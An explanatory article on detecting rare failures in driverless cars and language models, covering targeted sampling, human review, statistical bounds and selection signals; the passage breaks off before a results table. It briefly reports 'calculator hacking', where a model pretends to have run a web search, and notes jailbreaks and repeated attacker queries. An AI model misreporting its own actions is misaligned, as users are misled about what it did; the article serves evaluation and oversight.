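# Finding rare failures in real operation: targeted sampling, human review and what it does for evaluation

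## What is a rare operational event, and what must people do about it?

A rare operational event is a situation or behaviour that occurs so seldom in a system's real use that a test set of ordinary size will probably contain no example of it. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty driverless car run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, which Texas law forbids. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

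Rare operational events matter because of scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly be missing from the test, but it will occur about a thousand times in every billion queries, and somebody will then have to deal with it.

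### Environment, distribution, failure

The operational environment is the real setting where people use a system, including its surroundings and any connected systems. In Austin, it included a 35 mph street in clear daylight, a stopped bus with its lights on, a helper in another state, and five other vehicles that passed the bus, as the Waymo did.

The operational distribution, which software engineers usually call the operational profile, is how often each kind of situation occurs in that environment. Nobody can list every situation a car or a chat model might meet, so an assessor divides use into classes and counts how many cases in a usage log fall into each. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for teams of language-model agents, using classes based on features that predict difficulty, such as task type. The counting has to continue after release because the mix of situations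 shifts. Counts from a single car would reveal such a shift slowly, so *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes pooling the counts from all running cars in one central profile.

A failure is an outcome that breaks a stated requirement, as judged by a stated procedure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls the judging procedure an oracle and distinguishes it from the failure itself, since the procedure can miss real failures and flag acceptable outcomes. A failure also need not cause harm. The Austin car hurt nobody but still failed, because it was required to stay put.

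With these pieces the probability of failure is

p = P(failure) = Σ P(x) · q(x),

where the sum runs over all situations x, P(x) is the probability of x under the operational distribution, and q(x) is the chance that the system fails in x. For a program that always does the same thing with the same input, q(x) is either 0 or 1, and p is simply the total probability of the situations in which the program fails. One can also read p as a long-run share: draw situations from the distribution again and again, independently, and p is the fraction that end in failure.

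So p depends on both the system and how it is used. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. The same model would fail on about 16% of questions from a user who asks four of the easier kind for every one of the harder kind, and on about 38% if that ratio were reversed.

A failure rate also needs a unit, which might be the trip, the mile or the hour for a driverless car, and the single response or the whole conversation for a language model. Converting between units requires further assumptions. The rate needs a denominator too. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings between the start of the school year and a Waymo software recall in December. To get p from this count,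 one would have to divide it by the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered in the same period.

### Three things that people call rare

An unusual situation has a small P(x), but the system may well fail every time one occurs. For a driverless car, one such situation is a power cut that puts out traffic lights across a city, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. For a chat model with tools, it might be a web search that fails halfway through a task. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues remark in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended. Ordinary records contain few such cases, so engineers have to wait for them, search for them or build them.

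An unusual failure in a common situation is a different problem, because there are many such situations and the difficulty is spotting the few that went wrong. The Austin case is an example, since school buses stop on the same streets every school morning. An example in chat is "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues measured it at 35.2 in every 100,000 turns of real ChatGPT traffic with GPT-5.4, or roughly one turn in 2,800. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a cruder failure, in which a misconfigured server occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

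Another kind of rare event is an unusual output from a single fixed input. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a question ninety-nine times and give a dangerous answer the hundredth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They found many queries with a probability above zero but below 0.01, even among jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that seemed not to work. Software bugs can also make outputs vary. One of Anthropic's bugs was in a compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

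Driving software can vary in the same way. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), Baidu's driving system Apollo often gave different results in simulator runs with identical settings, and many of the failures were not fully reproducible. The paper attributes this mainly to Apollo, but simulators can also cause variation. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites work by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in the simulator CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning liable to pass on one run and fail on another, because of quirks in the simulator. Experimenters tend to discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky and leaves them out of its dataset. That is reasonable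 if the simulator caused the variation, but not if the driving software did, because those cases are worth keeping.

How we classify a failure depends partly on how precisely we describe the situation. "Customer asks for a refund" covers thousands of wordings, which a model may handle very differently. Zhao reports a study by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy changed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A failure that seems to occur once in a thousand refund requests may therefore occur almost every time for one unusual phrasing. An engineer can check by running the exact recorded input many times. One rerun without a failure is weak evidence, because a query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 produces no failure 99 times in 100.

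### The operator and the reviewer

An operator handles a case while it is happening. The remote assistant in Michigan was an operator, and so is a person who approves or refuses a step that a software agent proposes. A reviewer labels a recorded or simulated case afterwards. Sometimes one person does both jobs, but the two have different requirements.

An operator needs time to look before the situation changes. In Austin, another car passed the bus between the question and the answer. An operator also needs context, which in Austin meant a view of the lights and the stop arms. Why the assistant answered "No" was still under investigation when the NTSB published its account in March 2026, so it is too early to assume that the assistant saw the scene clearly and misread it. Finally, an operator needs the authority to put a decision into effect. The agency defines remote assistance as information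 or advice to the vehicle, but in Austin a one-word answer was enough to set the car moving. After a Waymo car and a student pedestrian collided in Santa Monica, the remote assistant needed more than a yes-or-no prompt. The NTSB reports that the assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, where it stayed until the police came.

Ordinary chat often has no operator, only the user. Customer service is closer to driving. Zhao imagines a support model that answers billing questions and can recommend escalation but cannot act on the account. The person who picks up the escalated case is the operator and needs to see the conversation and be able to correct the bill.

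The reviewer is under less time pressure, at least on any single case, but has only what was recorded. The Austin bus had stop-arm cameras, which are made to catch drivers who fail to stop, and video evidence let investigators reconstruct who passed and when. Chat logs can be harder to access. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when its engineers may read conversations that users have not reported, which protects users but also kept engineers from seeing the problem cases they needed. The reviewer also needs a written requirement to judge against and the authority to overrule the operator's account or mark a case as doubtful.

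That authority matters because a live answer should not be used as a label. If a log recorded the assistant's "No" as the truth about that morning, it would show no active school bus and therefore nothing wrong with driving on, and the statistics would omit the failure.

### Three reasons to sample

Reviewers can label only a small part of what a large system does, so someone has to choose which part. People may sample to discover a new kind of failure, to estimate how often a known one occurs, or to collect cases for repair.

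A single example can be enough for discovery, where breadth matters most. An estimate requires each case to have a known chance of selection. The simplest way to achieve this is to draw cases at random from the operational distribution. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) points out that this is what allows a tester to draw conclusions about reliability after deployment. Repair requires many examples of one failure, with enough detail to trace the cause. Zhao compares fault-finding to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner does badly, and reliability assessment to the driving test. Lessons would be a poor basis for estimating the learner's accident rate because they concentrate on those weak manoeuvres.

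Suppose a chat service handles a million conversations in a week. A hundred contain a failure the company already knows about, so that failure's prevalence (the share of cases that show it) is 1 in 10,000. Two contain a different failure that nobody has noticed.

A reviewer who draws 10,000 conversations at random can expect one case of the known failure, and has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none. The resulting estimate is unbiased but imprecise, one case is little to base a repair on, and there is only about a 2% chance that the sample contains the unnoticed failure. Suppose a filter instead picks out 500 conversations that resemble the known failure, and 80 of them are genuine cases. That gives the repair team plenty to work with, but the 16% rate is 1,600 times the true one. It can't be used as an estimate unless the analyst knows how likely each conversation was to be picked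 and corrects for this with sampling weights. The unnoticed failure very probably stays unnoticed, because the filter selects only for the known one. Reading 500 conversations chosen to be as different from one another as possible might turn up one case of the unnoticed failure, but would give neither a rate nor enough examples to be useful.

Automated searches for failures tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

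Williams and colleagues tested how well a sample chosen for difficulty predicts whether a given kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common once a new model is in use. The sample was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among 13 comparisons in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the set gave the right direction in 7, about as many as guessing would. Replay, in which the new model answers a random sample of recorded conversations from an earlier deployment, gave the right direction in 12. The gap is wide, although 13 comparisons are few and OpenAI's own automated graders supplied the labels.

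OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay method, as the company ran it, could detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. The paper still relies on targeted tests with difficult prompts for severe failures rarer than that.

When repairing software, it is a mistake to count faults without considering how often each one causes a failure. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. This arithmetic treats all failures as equally bad, but a team may be right to fix a very rare fault that could kill someone.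 Rare failures also add up in a widely used product. If the 5,000-year interval refers to one installation, 5,000 installations will together have about one failure a year from each such fault.

The work follows a fixed order: sample, review, measure, change the system, measure again. The Austin school bus case has gone through part of it. The school district reported that cars had passed its stopped buses, the federal road-safety regulator opened an evaluation on 17 October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo notified the regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The incident of 12 January came after that, and another followed two days later. In the first, the car had stopped correctly and a person gave the wrong answer, which a change to the driving software may not fix. The two incidents show that the failure still happens. Only a second measurement can show whether it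 happens less often than before, and that requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update.

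## Why does ordinary testing miss rare events?

Ordinary testing takes cases much as they come from the operational distribution, runs the system on them and counts the failures. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026), an article from a certification company, warns that when failures are rare a tester can use up most of the budget on cases in which nothing happens. Simple arithmetic shows how bad this gets. If each case fails with the same probability p, and no case affects another, then

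P(no failure in n tests) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

A chat service that fails once in 100,000 uses and handles ten million uses a day would produce about 100 failures every day. A test of 10,000 cases would still show no failures about 90% of the time, because the chance that every case passes is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905. The developer would need about 300,000 test cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

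A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the chat service, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true rate, so the clean test is compatible with 3,000 failures a day.

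Estimating the rate itself takes far more cases. In n tests with failure rate p, the number of failures has a mean of np and, when p is small, a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(np), which depends only on the number of failures. A hundred failures give an error of 10%, and four give 50%. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes about ten million tests to get a hundred failures. Running that many may be feasible, but at a minute per case, human reviewers would need about 167,000 hours to judge them, or more than 80 working years.

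Ordinary testing often gives no usable estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a language model gives an output a small enough probability, an estimate from plain sampling will almost certainly be zero. The estimate will be zero whether a failure occurs once in a million uses or once in a trillion. At ten million uses a day, the first happens ten times a day and the second about once in 270 years.

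### Life-critical software and driverless miles

Engineers faced this problem long before chat services existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied the same formula to programs that control systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A tester with one copy of the system would wait over a million years, on average, for one failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait would still be 114 years, and a failure rate estimated from one failure has a relative error of 100%.

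Even if testers repair each bug as it appears, finding the remaining bugs can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli projected the trend in failure probability using data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0026 after the third, but only to 0.0008 after the sixth. On their trend line, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last of those bugs would alone take about 340,000 years. They fitted the line to only six points, so the figure should not be treated as a forecast, but even a thousandth of that time, 340 years, would be too long to test.

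Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure probability per input. They think a changing one would make the problem harder, since the tester would have to estimate a separate rate for each moment of the mission. Their result depends on how often the system acts. A flight-control program takes about ten inputs a second, so it has 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour flight. By their figures, a system with one input a month could meet the same requirement after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A chat model falls somewhere between the two. Its developer can run many queries in parallel, but somebody still has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli say this often takes longer than running the test.

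Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

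The best-known calculation for driverless cars is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they match or beat the 2013 safety record of American drivers.

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
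|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Smaller improvements take even more driving to detect. Showing a death rate 5% below the human rate would take 215 billion miles.

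Kalra and Paddock intended these numbers as minimums. They treated the human rate as exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and many crashes go unreported. They also assumed that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout the driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contributor to the System Safety mailing list finds such calculations useful for exposing overconfident claims, but objects that they ignore everything about a car except the miles it has driven. All developers of driverless cars take precautions that justify some confidence in advance, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

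Prior evidence can make up for missing test miles when the alternative engineers want to rule out is a very bad car, but it helps much less when the alternative is a slightly substandard one. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car just meets its target failure rate, and believe that otherwise it fails ten times as often. If they drive the distance over which a car on target would fail once on average, and see no failures, Bayes' rule raises their confidence above 99.9%. If the alternative is instead a car that fails 1.5 times as often as the target, the same miles raise their confidence only to about 94%.

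### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rarity makes a safe system harder to build as well as to test. A developer trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in small steps. The direction of each step is given by the gradient, which is an average over a batch of examples. When only one example in a million is relevant to safety, most batches contain none, and the gradient is mostly noise from uneventful driving.

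Liu and Feng compare the variance of the usual average with that of an average that sets the contribution of every uneventful example to zero. If safety-critical events make up a fraction 10^(−r) of the data, the usual average has at least 10^r times the variance of the other. They describe this as exponential growth, but it is exponential only in r, which counts powers of ten. An event that is ten times rarer makes the minimum ratio ten times larger. The result assumes that the uneventful examples cancel out on average and that gradients are about as large in uneventful driving as in dangerous moments. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold roughly at the start of training, and say that neither has to hold exactly in practice.

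The rarity of dangerous events in driving differs from the familiar problem of unbalanced training data. Existing remedies cope with up to about a thousand common examples for each rare one, but in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. Weather, road layout and the behaviour of other road users combine into an enormous number of situations, and the dangerous ones are scattered among them. As a car becomes safer, it also meets fewer dangerous situations, so its developer has fewer examples to use for further improvements.

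In the preprint of the same work, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that the training data must contain both crashes and near misses in which the car avoided a crash, because the network needs examples of right and wrong responses.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Fleets have grown much larger since Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost exactly the smallest mileage in RAND's figures for deaths. Its fleet drove about 50 million of those miles in the last three months of that period, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), more than RAND's hypothetical fleet would cover in two years.

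This is enough for serious injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 58 expected and 3 observed. A count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so luck can't explain the gap. Waymo made this comparison itself, but an outside study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of US car insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

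Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to tell whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the human rate of 2013, that distance would bring about three deaths. Federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car struck the rider. Waymo's statistics count crashes regardless of fault. Once the record contains a death, the rule of three no longer applies, and the 95% upper bound is at least 4.7/n, or about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 is below that bound, so Waymo's death rate could be either lower or higher than the human rate. Clubic also notes that Waymo doesn't yet have the mileage to assess fatal crashes separately. Driving the 11 billion miles in the table would take 55 years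 at 50 million miles a quarter.

The same problem arises when the serious injuries are split by city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a car no safer than they are would have none about 15% of the time. An average over many cities can also hide a city where the cars do worse. Clubic reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', although this figure too is based on only part of the miles.

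Crash counts leave out failures that don't cause a collision, such as a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anything. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such edge cases. It also reports that David Harkey, president of the IIHS, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

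### Why more tests of the same kind do not cure it

So far p has been a single fixed number that a large enough test could measure. Three features of real use spoil this.

Failures can be common overall even when each kind is rare. Suppose a system has 10,000 kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in ten million. Together they cause one use in every thousand to fail. A test of 10,000 cases finds about ten failures, nearly all of different kinds. If the team repairs all ten kinds, the failure rate falls by only 0.1 per cent, and the next test of that size finds about ten more failures. An analyst can estimate the combined probability of the unseen kinds from the number of kinds that have appeared only once, but finding those unseen kinds by random testing takes longer and longer.

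The mix of situations a system meets in operation also changes. Suppose one class of situation makes up 1 in 10,000 cases and the system fails in half of them. This adds 5 failures per 100,000 cases, and a modest test could easily contain none of them. If the service moves to a city where the class makes up 1 in 100 cases, it adds 5 failures per 1,000, even though the software is the same. If no situation is more than ten times as common in the new setting, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so ten times the old upper bound still holds. There is no such limit for situations that never occurred in the old setting.

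Driverless cars will still meet many situations of that kind. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) points out that Waymo's comparison covers no freeways and almost no snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that as Waymo spreads to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep meeting new situations for which they have no prepared response. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how the cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no incident in Phoenix involving freeway construction, so counting crashes there would not have revealed the problem.

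Attackers do not draw their queries from the operational distribution. The failure rate p gives little weight to uncommon situations, but an attacker looks for any situation in which the system is likely to fail, however uncommon. Ordinary users may type a certain odd wording once in a billion queries, so it adds almost nothing to p. But if that wording always makes the model fail, anyone who discovers it can cause failures at will and tell others how. Attackers can also repeat a query that usually doesn't work. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 has a 95% chance of causing at least one failure in 300 attempts.

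A low measured failure rate gives little reassurance about deliberate misuse. Kalra and Paddock list cyberattacks among the serious new risks that driverless cars could bring, but their mileage figures can't account for this risk, because miles driven without an attack show very little about how the car would behave during one. Random sampling does not measure how much skill, time and money an attacker needs, which is the useful quantity for attacks.

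### When failures come in clusters

All the formulas above assume that cases are independent, but real failures often happen together. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights, many driverless cars faced the same unusual situation at once. Similarly, a misconfigured server can spoil many answers in a row.

Clustering makes a test much less informative than its size suggests. Suppose cases come in blocks of 50 that pass or fail together. A test of 10,000 cases then provides only as much information as 200 independent cases. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no failures rises from 90% to 99.8%, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. Ten million tests still contain about 100 failures on average, but these come from only about two blocks, so the relative error of the estimated rate is around 70%, compared with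 10% if the cases were independent.

Engineers face a related problem when they rely on backups. If three separately written programs vote on every output and each fails once in 100,000 hours, two should fail together only about once in ten billion hours, provided their failures are independent. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A tester would struggle to notice such joint failures in an ultra-reliable system. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than expected. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the tester might well conclude that the versions were independent.

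A tester can reduce the clustering by drawing cases at random from a long log instead of taking a consecutive stretch. This helps only with the kinds of trouble the log contains. For example, no sampling method will find a citywide power cut in a six-month log if none happened during those months.

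## How are rare events picked out of live operation?

In a large service, software chooses most of the cases that reviewers read. It uses signals, which are values it can compute for any case before anyone knows whether the system failed. Some signals are either present or absent, such as a user complaint. Others are risk scores, which should be higher where failure is more likely. Signals are used only to select cases, and a reviewer still has to judge what happened.

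### Rules, interventions and complaints

The simplest signal is a hand-written trigger, a rule about the values in a log. A driving team might save every moment when a car brakes hard, or when it detects a school bus with flashing lights and keeps moving. A chat team might save every conversation in which a tool returns an error. A rule that looked for Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions would have picked out the garbled answers from Anthropic's misconfigured server. Triggers take few resources, and it is clear why a rule picked a case. But they work only for failures that somebody has thought of, and they rely on what the system recorded. If a car's software mistakes a school bus for a lorry, a rule about school buses won't fire.

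A log can also record each time a person takes the wheel, refuses a step that an agent proposes or rewrites a model's draft. These interventions can catch failures that no rule describes, because a person noticed something wrong. But people also intervene out of caution, and then nobody knows whether the system would have failed. The count also depends on how closely people watch, so if a company halves its supervision, interventions may halve without the system getting any better. When the operator makes the mistake, there is no intervention to log. In the Austin school bus case, the remote assistant answered the car's request for help and overrode nothing. A team that regularly sampled such requests, rather than only interventions, would have had a chance of finding the case.

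Complaints can reveal failures that leave no trace in the system's own data, as the Austin school district's did. But they arrive late and undercount failures. If one affected user in fifty complains, a hundred failures produce two complaints. Users also can't report failures they don't notice, such as when a model gives the right sum but only pretended to search the web. In content moderation, someone may well appeal when the platform removes their harmless post, but a threatening post wrongly left up in a private group may never reach anyone who wants to report it.

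### Uncertainty and disagreement

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the largest of these. Another common measure is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when the model gives every class the same probability. Both take little computation, and they catch borderline cases well as long as the model's probabilities are reliable.

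Rare events often can't be picked out of live operation. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) sorted images of handwritten digits by a model's confidence and took four-fifths of their sample from the least confident fifth of the images. With well-trained models, this matched the precision of random sampling with 20% to 38% as many labels. They then trained three more models on data in which they had swapped the labels of two digits, such as 8 and 0. For these models, the same method needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling. The models had learned the wrong labels and assigned them with high confidence, so many errors were among the high-confidence images, from which the method took few samples.

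For a language model that writes free text, confidence is harder to define. The model may spread its probability over many wordings of one correct answer, or assign a high probability to a fluent but false one.

Comparing two models' predictions can reveal some confident errors, because the second model may be right where the first is wrong. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used disagreement to choose which examples to label when estimating a language model's average error on classification tasks. A surrogate model, which needs less compute, makes its own predictions, and the examples on which the two models differ most are the most likely to be selected. In the main experiments, this reduced the error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the evaluation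 of a model ten times its size.

Two models that learned from similar data may make the same mistake and so not disagree, which is why it helps to choose a surrogate from a different family. On a hard set of exam questions, Google's small Gemma-3 was a particularly efficient surrogate for Meta's larger Llama models, which Berrada and colleagues take as a sign that diversity helps. Sampling by disagreement also picks up cases where the label is wrong and the model is right. In the one set-up where the method failed badly, the researchers found that 75% of the 45 examples with the highest loss had incorrect labels.

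### Running a new version silently

Before replacing a model, a team can run the new version alongside the deployed one, in what engineers often call shadow mode. Both versions receive the same live inputs, but only the deployed version acts. Software logs the cases where their outputs differ, and reviewers decide which version was right. If the versions differ in one case in a thousand, a million cases yield a thousand for review. This catches new failures before they can affect anyone and also finds old failures that the new version has fixed.

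Text outputs are harder to compare because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice. It helps to compare decisions instead, such as whether the model refuses or which tool it calls. Running the deployed version twice on the same inputs shows how much disagreement arises by chance.

Silent running misses every failure that both versions share. It also becomes less informative once the versions act differently. If the new driving software would have braked and the deployed software did not, the rest of the recording shows what happened without braking. In a chat, the user's next message responds to the deployed model. A silent agent must not send a second email or cancel a real booking, so engineers have to give it simulated tool results. Replaying recorded conversations has most of the same limits, but it puts no load on the live service.

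### Why uncertain is not the same as rare

The remaining signal is how far an input is from past data. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and a second model estimates how common such a list was in earlier data. An unusual list suggests an unusual situation. This method finds new situations even when the network's confidence is high, but it misses failures on inputs that look familiar. It also flags many odd cases that the system handles well.

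*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) distinguishes rare objects from hard ones. An object is rare if the training data contained few like it, so more examples would help. An object is hard if the sensors capture too little of it, for instance because a lorry hides most of it, and more examples would then help very little. A model can be uncertain about either kind, so measuring uncertainty is not enough to identify the rare ones.

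The experiment used 1,150 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. The team trained a detector on labels for 10% of the training scenes and withheld the labels for the rest. Each method then picked 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those remaining, for human labelling, where a track is one object followed through a scene. The team used vehicles more than 7 metres long as a proxy for rare vehicles.

Jiang and colleagues measured uncertainty by training five copies of the detector from different random starting points and computing the variance of their scores for each object. They removed hard objects by keeping only those within 50 metres that returned more than 200 points to the car's lidar, a laser scanner. They measured rarity by training a normalizing flow, a model that learns a probability density p over the features x, and scoring each object by −log p(x).

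| How the tracks were picked | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, with hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Rarity of features | 30.6% |
| Rarity of features, with hard objects removed | 31.9% |

Removing hard objects nearly doubled the share of large vehicles among the uncertain tracks, so many of the tracks that weren't large vehicles were hard rather than rare. The difference between hard and rare also mattered for retraining. In one comparison, the team used the withheld labels to pick tracks on which the detector really was wrong or unsure. After retraining on these, it scored only 0.34 for large vehicles on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 for a detector trained on all the labels. The combined rarity method, with an automatic labeller labelling the tracks that nobody had labelled by hand, reached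 0.57. The same kind of training without the picked tracks gave 0.44.

A hand-written trigger that picked the vehicles with the largest predicted boxes improved detection of large vehicles, but its overall result was lower, probably because it missed other kinds of rarity. The rarest objects in the dataset included a motorcycle under a trailer and a truck's loading ramp, which few people would think to write a rule for. Some of the rarest "objects" were labelling mistakes.

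The test used a fixed dataset and treated size as a rough proxy for rarity, so it doesn't show how many rare failures the method would find in a live fleet. The filter that removes hard objects also suits training better than assessment, because a count of failures has to include the hard cases. For example, a fast car that doesn't detect a pedestrian 60 metres away has failed, even if the pedestrian was hard to detect.

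How well distance works depends on how one measures it. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) tried several measures on models that predict a steering angle from a road image. With one model, 200 images drawn at random contained on average 17.7 errors of at least 12.5 degrees. Favouring images that produced unusual activity inside the network raised this average to 32.8. Another measure favoured images that were badly rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, because it should do worse on unfamiliar images. This raised the average only to 18.7.

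### Imitating operation or looking for failures

Researchers in software testing have studied how to spend a fixed labelling budget on a large set of unlabelled operational data. One approach, cross-entropy sampling, chooses a sample that resembles the whole set as closely as possible. Li and colleagues proposed it to replace sampling by confidence, which is fragile.

The method uses the last hidden layer, the final set of internal values from which a network computes its answer. It divides each neuron's output range into 20 sections and records the share of the operational data in each. The sample starts with 30 random examples. The method then forms 300 random groups of five, adds the group that brings the sample's shares closest to those of the full set, and repeats this until the budget runs out. It measures closeness by the cross-entropy −Σ P(z) log Q(z), averaged over the neurons, where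 P(z) is the full set's share in section z and Q(z) is the sample's. Lower values mean a closer match, and for a given P the minimum occurs when Q equals P.

In 20 experiments with handwritten digits, road images and photographs, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. It kept its advantage on the models with swapped labels. But the saving shrank as the models improved, from 41% of the labels for a digit model with 93.1% accuracy to 29% for one with 98.7%. A sample that faithfully imitates the operational data also contains few failures if those data contain few.

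*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a sampling method designed to find failures. The first example is drawn at random. Each later draw is also random with probability 0.2, and otherwise uses probabilities based on a risk score, such as low confidence or distance from the training data. The score takes effect once the sample contains an example whose score passes a threshold, which should steer later draws towards clusters of failures. The reviewers' labels do not change these probabilities, so they cannot correct for a misleading score during sampling.

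The researchers gave each method 200 labels from sets of 10,000 images and averaged the number of failures over 30 runs. The first two sets contain images of digits, and the others contain images of everyday objects and animals.

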